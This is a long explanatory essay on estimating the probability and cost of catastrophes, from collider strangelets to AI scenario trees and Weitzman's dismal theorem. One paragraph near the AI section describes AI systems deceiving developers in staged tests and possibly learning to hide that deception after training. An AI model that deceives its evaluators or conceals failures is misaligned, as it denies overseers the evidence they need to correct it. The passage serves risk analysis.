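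They gave no probability, but one later became famous. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have called off the test if the chance of disaster had been more than three in a million, and the calculations had come out slightly below that. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 analysis that could have produced that number. Bethe, whom Kent reached through an intermediary, believed that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

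The figure is more informative as a limit on acceptable risk than as an estimate of the actual risk. Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton did think a risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected harm at that risk was roughly 7,000 deaths.

Later work made the physicists' conclusion much firmer. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded, and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains. The evidence was thinner in 1945. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further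 from what they knew.

### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them and mentioned strangelets in passing as another possibility.

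A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt each condition, and argued that a disaster would require several independent arguments to be wrong at once.

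This is an event tree without numbers, and it has the same weakness as the chemical plant example because several of the arguments rely on the same theory of how quarks behave. The physicists acknowledged that their ability to make complicated predictions with this theory was imperfect, and they trusted it only where it suggested a safety margin of many orders of magnitude.

They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

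Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that the Moon's survival might not show that colliders are safe. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and those stars would later explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how many strangelets there can be. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

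Kent multiplied the limits from both papers by the 6 billion people then alive:

| Source of the limit | Highest chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year run | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
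| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The claim about 500 million years was also mistaken, because at the limit Dar and colleagues had calculated, running the machine for that long would produce one expected destruction of the Earth.

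For comparison, Kent used British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that might kill about five people. Dividing the expected deaths, about five in a million a year, by the world's population gives an acceptable risk of killing everyone of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) a year. Dar and colleagues' main upper bound on the risk is about two million times higher.

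Alvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people on Earth. His objection rests on a sound point, which Kent also made, that these are upper limits and the evidence is just as compatible with a risk of zero. The figure of 120 deaths is the most that the evidence allows, not a prediction. But if a limit is the only reassurance available, people have to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit.

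The limits were also weaker than they appeared. Kent noted in 2015 that the Moon calculation assumes cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet, on average, over the Moon's lifetime, which would still have left the Moon a 37 percent chance of surviving. The usual 95 percent confidence standard makes each limit three times weaker, as the rule of three would suggest.

In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew the remark, refined the figures and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They wrote that their case rested on the physics. They also pointed out that inventing an unlikely kind of strangelet to escape the Moon argument does not make RHIC any more likely to produce one. Kent did not dispute the physics. Kent's criticism shows that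 the survival of the Moon and stars was not enough reassurance by itself, but it leaves open how much the theory adds.

### A repair that needed repairing

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety, because of the effect later called anthropic shadow. They proposed using when the Earth formed instead. They argued that if cosmic disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have appeared early, before disaster reached them, but the Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. Assuming that colliders are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year.

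Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that this repair contained a fundamental error. A black hole or strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last 4 billion years as one that formed early, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's late formation. Kent added that, on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, colliders might be only ten times less dangerous than nature, rather than a thousand times.

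The first objection is weaker for one type of disaster. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, in a bubble that expands at the speed of light. Such a bubble would ruin a region whether or not its planets had formed. Tegmark and Bostrom needed the Earth's age most for this case, because for strangelets and black holes they could also point to other planets and very old stars that still exist.

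CERN, the European physics laboratory, faced similar questions about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already matched the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Microscopic black holes posed the same problem of speed as strangelets, because a fast one without an electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop such black holes, and these stars have survived. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability.

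One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, did give a figure in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports it as a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody could be that confident that their reasoning contained no mistake.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that do not overlap:

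P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning is right. Suppose the report gives one in a billion, 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if this one did. Then:

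P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Calling the disaster impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but does not change the second term.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected risk, when the report gives 1 in a billion |
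|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in the report's argument could also mean that it overstated the danger, but a risk of one in a billion can hardly fall and can rise a great deal. If a report gave a very high probability of disaster, doubt about its argument would lower the estimate. Doubt barely changes a moderate estimate. For example, a possible flaw might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent.

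Ord and colleagues also applied the correction to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that their argument was wrong and that reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

### How often are such arguments wrong?

Retraction rates give some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked as strictly as the best ones do. Biomedical papers are an imperfect reference class for physics. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

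Ord and colleagues also divided the ways of going wrong into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are all good enough, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Competent scientists and engineers have made each type of error. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. Los Alamos, whose physicists had been right about the atmosphere, predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the model had ignored reactions involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

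Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the strangelet paper by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the yearly risk the paper reported.

### The last term

P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues write that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC, so they worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, P(X) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If 1 safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low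 without an argument for it, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word on the collider's safety.

This puts the burden of proof on the people running the experiment, which is reasonable when everyone's life is at stake. But 0.15 percent may be a less demanding standard than it sounds, because most flaws in an argument leave its conclusion true. A sign error might make a limit twice as weak without meaning that the experiment would create strangelets. P(X | not A) is roughly the risk one would assign if the argument had never existed, and for many strange doomsday scenarios that risk is already tiny.

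Past experience hardly helps in estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Scientists have worried that experiments might ignite the atmosphere, collapse empty space, or create dangerous strangelets or black holes. None of these disasters has happened, but four harmless cases rule out very little. The safe running of RHIC and the LHC since then does not help much either, because they would almost certainly have run safely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

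A second argument is more useful if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The LHC safety case had three layers. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate almost at once. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the survival of dense stars limits the harm they can do. Each later layer gives an estimate of the risk if the one before it is wrong. Ord and colleagues thought this made the case significantly stronger, though the layers share some physics and so are not fully independent.

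An opponent's estimate can be used in the same way. If Fouchier's calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is right in that case, the chance of an outbreak is between 0.5 and 6 in a million per worker-year, and Fouchier's own figure adds almost nothing to it.

When nobody can offer a second argument or a rival estimate, the last term is a judgement about how plausible the danger looks. Ord and colleagues accept that people could abuse this reasoning, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that we know of no way a pencil could do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. The correction applies only when informed people take a mechanism for the catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

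### Scenario trees for AI

Researchers have recently begun to adapt these methods to advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk modeling should both map the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how harmful each path is. The paper found that published work usually did only one of the two. AI companies mostly measured what their models could do, for example on tests of hacking or biology. The paper treats these test scores as only an input to a risk estimate, because they do not measure how many people would try to misuse the model, whether defences would stop them, or how much damage would follow.

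A scenario tree for a cyberattack might have four steps: a criminal group tries to use a model, the model gives it an ability it lacked, the attack gets past the target's defences, and the attack causes a disaster. Few of these steps have a failure rate on record, so analysts ask experts. In a structured elicitation, each expert gives a range for the probability of each step. The analysts also ask questions whose answers they know, to find out which experts' ranges can be trusted. A computer then picks a value for each step at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the whole path.

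The final range can be very wide. If experts can only say that each of four steps has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the product lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The likely range shrinks to a factor of about 100 if the errors are independent, because some cancel, but it stays near the full factor of 10,000 if the same bias affects every estimate.

The steps may also depend on one another, as the safeguards at the chemical plant did. A model that helps attackers write better code may also help them avoid detection. Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates tended to overlook such links. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each step depends on the others. These networks can be updated when new evidence arrives, but Jackson and colleagues warn that large ones are hard to compute and need many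 numbers that experts find difficult to give.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and reported that the field has not agreed on what good AI risk modelling looks like. They also doubt that the nuclear industry's methods can be applied to AI without changes. Event trees work best when engineers can list the important failures in advance, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. One framework they describe uses broad bands of risk instead of a single probability and requires assessors to write down their assumptions.

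*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends such rough estimates on the grounds that risk managers in many fields have to rely on expert judgement and that doing nothing is also a decision. These are good reasons to make an estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think, in *Dark Speculation*, that the greatest difficulty comes before anyone assigns a probability. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. A tree can include only the first two groups. In the correction for flawed arguments, the third group belongs under "not A", because a list of dangers with a large gap is an inadequate model.

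Carpenter and colleagues propose having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the people who invent a scenario do not also decide how likely it is. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the south-west. Repeating this process should identify more dangers that nobody had imagined, but nobody can measure how many remain.

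Precursors could help check such estimates if people can see them. The reliability engineer in the MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Developers sometimes place an AI system in a staged situation to see whether it will deceive them, and if it does, the failure is evident. If they then train it to pass the test, it may become more honest or just better at hiding deception. In the second case, fewer precursors would be recorded while the danger stayed the same or grew.

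## Counting the harm when the loss could be everyone

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about how to count the harm. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains a decision to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman had just founded. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

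0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This works only if 0.1 percent means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10 percent risk would fall to 9.99 percent, saving an expected 820,000 lives.

Gowers counted only the people alive today. A finance ministry would want the answer in money, and some philosophers would add the people who might be born later. Depending on what is counted, the same 0.1 percentage points of risk can amount to a few trillion dollars or ten trillion lives.

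### The value of a statistical life

Governments convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, estimated from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to ask people what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

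The method becomes unreliable when the risk to each person is large. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than annual US GDP per person. Avoiding a 50 percent risk would be worth $5 million, which few people could raise. Wealth limits what people can pay to avoid a risk, but nothing limits what they might demand to accept it, because the money would be of little use to them if they died. The two amounts are close when the risk is tiny but move apart as it grows, so a single price can't represent both for a large risk.

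The expected number of deaths also leaves out who bears the risk. In one case, two people each have a 50 percent chance of dying. In another, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so a standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same value to preventing either. But Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that the person certain to die might put no limit on the value of surviving.

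Gowers's example avoids most of this trouble. Everyone could die, but the proposed change in each person's risk is only 1 in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 at the usual American rate. For 330 million Americans, that adds up to $3.3 trillion, or about a tenth of a year's GDP. Pricing extinction itself gives much stranger results. The judge Richard Posner valued each life at $28 million, a high figure chosen to reflect the horror of extinction. He multiplied it by a future population of 12 billion and got $336 quadrillion, which is more than 3,000 years of world output at $100 trillion a year. Nobody could pay such a sum, so it is useful only when multiplied by a small probability.

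### What Jones would spend

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones argues that if AI carries a comparable risk of killing people alive today, a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about later generations.

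The baseline calculation assumes a single 1 percent risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. By the time the danger arrives, people have fewer years left to lose, and with a small discount for the delay, the figure falls to about 120. A shortcut then gives the share of GDP to spend each year:

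(removable risk × value of remaining life) − 1 / (effectiveness × years of spending)

= (0.5 × 0.01 × 120) − 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

That is 40 percent of GDP. The shortcut is inaccurate for amounts this large, because each further dollar given up hurts more and removes less risk. When Jones solved the model properly, the answer was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

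| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best, for example, with an initial risk of 0.1 percent and the other baseline assumptions, because the first dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1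 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The 8.1 percent average comes from simulations in which an imaginary planner knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so the average is not quite a recommended budget. The least certain input is how well the spending works. Nobody has evidence that spending a year of GDP would halve the removable risk from AI, and the simulations let the fraction eliminated vary from zero to 99 percent.

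### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley asked a narrower question: would a particular package of measures pass the test that American agencies already apply to road safety? Their package covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and includes vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate the benefit as follows:

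1. The measures reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
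5. Since the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley put the cost at less than $400 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

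Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for nearly everything except the first step, the size of the risk reduction, which they had to judge. They defend their figure by saying that, across 1,000 versions of the world that fit the evidence, the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would fail the cautious version of the test. In Jones's baseline, the first 0.1 percentage points would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion, which is 25 times what Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of the gap is reasonable, because they picked cheap measures against three dangers while Jones modelled spending on one. But it also reflects how little anyone knows about how much safety spending reduces risk.

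### People who have not been born

These calculations barely distinguish extinction from a disaster that kills almost everyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the reference entry *Derek Parfit*, most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars.

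With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only present lives count, the second war does about 1 percent more harm. But survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity might last for millions of years. The second war ends that possibility, along with every unfinished project in science and art.

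Nick Bostrom tried to show the size of this loss with a scenario meant to be conservative. In it, a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, which makes 10¹⁶ (10,000 trillion) future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million expected lives, and Gowers's 0.1 percentage points would save 10 trillion.

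Numbers this large can justify almost any policy. A policy certain to kill a billion people would pass the test if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, since that would save 10 billion expected lives. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government guided by such sums would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for small reductions in risk, and would soon lose its voters' support. They therefore want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce the risk almost as much. Some people object to counting lives that never begin, because they think a person who never exists has not lost anything.

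In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but disputes the arithmetic. The reduction Bostrom describes applies to the total risk of extinction over a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about 2 in a million per century. Many people who make this argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Our actions now might reduce that risk, but they are unlikely to make the world safer a million centuries from now.

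If the risk stays high, a catastrophe avoided this century will probably happen in a later one. With the same risk r in every century, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average, or five centuries at 20 percent. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* concludes from this that people who think humanity is in great danger should put less value on each percentage point of risk they remove, because they should expect a shorter future.

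Thorstad applied the same corrections to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. In the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme originally cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 when he assumed a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century and a programme that affects only this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a background risk of 1 percent, the programme cost $13 to $50, which is still less than the charities.

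The future population could also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have an average of 1.66 children, the population shrinks, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Groups with large families might reverse the decline, but birth rates are falling in those groups too.

The table applies Gowers's 0.1 percentage points to each view of the future.

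| Who counts, and what the future holds | Expected lives lost in an extinction this century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million |
| Future births, with 1.66 children per woman | 20–30 billion | 20–30 million |
| 10 billion lives a century, with a 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | 50 million |
| The same, with a 1% risk in every century | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
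| The same, but the risk falls to 1 in 100,000 a century after this one | 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Bostrom's billion years without extinction | 10,000 trillion | 10 trillion |

The fifth row represents a theory called the time of perils. In this theory, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology, and the danger will fall permanently if people survive this period. Thorstad thinks the theory has little support. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

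Thorstad's corrections are arithmetically right, but how much they reduce the total depends on facts about the far future that nobody knows. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 1 percent chance should add 10 billion expected lives to the sum, 200 times as many as in the 20 percent row. The most optimistic theory a person takes seriously therefore dominates their average, even if it is probably false. It is a separate question, about how to make decisions, whether such a theory should count when its probability is tiny.

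### A thousand deaths at once

Expected deaths are the same whether 1,000 people die together or separately. Many people feel that the single disaster is worse, and some risk analysts have proposed weighting it more heavily by counting an accident with N deaths as N to the power α, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.2, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. A regulator can apply the same preference by requiring accidents with ten times as many deaths to be more than ten times as rare.

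The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for giving catastrophes extra weight by comparing three problems. One has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the least likely one first, because losing two thirds of the American population would do more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. The survivors would also lose hospitals, farms and a working government. Similarly, the American president and vice president travel separately because the country could replace one of them more easily than both at once.

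The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example that points the other way. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that everyone lives and a 1 in 4 chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but if they fly together, nobody in the family will have to mourn the others.

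Fairness can also be a reason to accept a higher risk of many deaths at once. In one survey, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. With equal doses, each islander would have a 10 percent chance of dying. If half the islanders received all the serum, their chance of dying would be 5 percent and everyone else's would be 15 percent. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses, although this made a very high death toll slightly more likely.

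Rheinberger and Treich found that most surveys showed no public wish to give large accidents extra weight. Of 222 people asked about the London Underground, 20 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. A study of 22 senior French officials found the opposite preference. Answers also change with the wording. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of people preferred to save 200 out of 600 for certain. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78 percent preferred to gamble on saving everyone. Most of these surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are poor evidence about how people would judge the end of a country or of humanity.

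Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected every formula based only on the number of deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), they argued that accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but it revealed weaknesses in other reactors.

Their approach fits both sides' examples better than an exponent on the number of deaths does. If a disaster would also destroy a government or cut off the food supply, an analyst can add those losses to the harm. Once those losses are counted, there is little argument for treating 1,000 deaths as worse merely because they happen together. For extinction, the main extra loss is the future that Parfit described.

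### Heavy tails

The size of the harm also creates a statistical problem. Statisticians often describe losses with a heavy tail using the Pareto distribution, in which every disaster kills at least m people and the chance that one kills more than x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

A smaller exponent a makes huge disasters more common. Adding up this probability over every possible size, as one adds up an F-N curve, gives the average loss per disaster:

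mean = a × m / (a − 1), if a is greater than 1

If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. When a is exactly 1, disasters become ten times rarer each time their size grows tenfold, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the mean. Because the distribution has no largest size, these amounts add up to infinity.

The table uses a minimum loss of 1,000 deaths.

| Exponent a | Mean deaths per disaster | Share of expected deaths from disasters that kill over a million | How often a disaster is that large |
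|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 or less | infinite | not defined | at least 1 in 1,000 |

With an exponent of 1.1, half of all expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than a million people, but only 1 disaster in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 disasters therefore has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. In records without one, the average death toll is about 5,500 per disaster, half the true average.

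Estimating the exponent from the same record still leaves the mean very uncertain. With 100 disasters and a true exponent of 1.1, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.9 and 1.3. An exponent of 1.3 gives a mean of a little over 4,000 deaths, while an exponent of 0.9 gives an infinite mean.

In a 2020 paper in *Nature Physics*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found a tail of this kind in the death tolls of 72 epidemics and pandemics from the past 2,500 years, each of which killed at least 1,000 people. The estimated exponent was below 1, so the raw formula gave an infinite average.

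No disease can kill more people than are alive, so the real average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted their method to include this limit. For example, if the exponent is 0.5, the minimum is 1,000 deaths and the maximum is 8 billion, the mean is about 5.7 million deaths per epidemic. About 1 in 2,800 epidemics would kill everyone, and these would account for half of the mean. The average across a record of 72 epidemics would be below 5.7 million about nine times in ten.

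The limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on events at the limit, which nobody has observed. It also depends on the same curve holding all the way up to extinction, which it may not, because a disease spreads less easily as people die or isolate themselves. History suggests that past averages are a poor guide to epidemics, but it gives much weaker evidence about how often an epidemic would kill everyone.

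### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached an infinite answer that remains infinite even if deaths are limited. He was studying how much to spend against climate change, and measured harm by lost consumption. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common version of this assumption, which Jones also uses, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.

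Suppose that the chance of falling to a tenth of today's consumption is 1 in 100, the chance of falling to a hundredth is 1 in 1,000, and so on. The expected value of having one more dollar in those futures is:

(0.01 × 100) + (0.001 × 10,000) + (0.0001 × 1,000,000) + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …

The sum grows without limit, so people should give up almost everything today to carry a single dollar into the worst futures. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. If each further step down were a thousand times less likely, rather than ten times, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the sum would be about 1.1. Weitzman argued that the heavier tail, where probabilities fall more slowly, was the natural assumption for the climate, because nobody has enough data to rule out extreme warming.

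William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He saw no good reason to accept the second condition, which implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even a minute chance of having nothing. The same reasoning would require unlimited spending against asteroids and several other dangers at once, so a government could not use it to divide its budget. Rheinberger and Treich note that later debate centred on this assumption about the value of consumption.

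Nordhaus was right that an infinite sum cannot be used to set a budget. Jones gets a finite answer, even for extinction, by giving each life a finite value. Weitzman agreed that a calculation needs some limit, but worried about how much the result would depend on it. In the example, the sum would be 11 if consumption could never fall below a hundredth of today's level, and 111 if the limit were a thousandth. We could not tell from any record of past losses which limit was correct.

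## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

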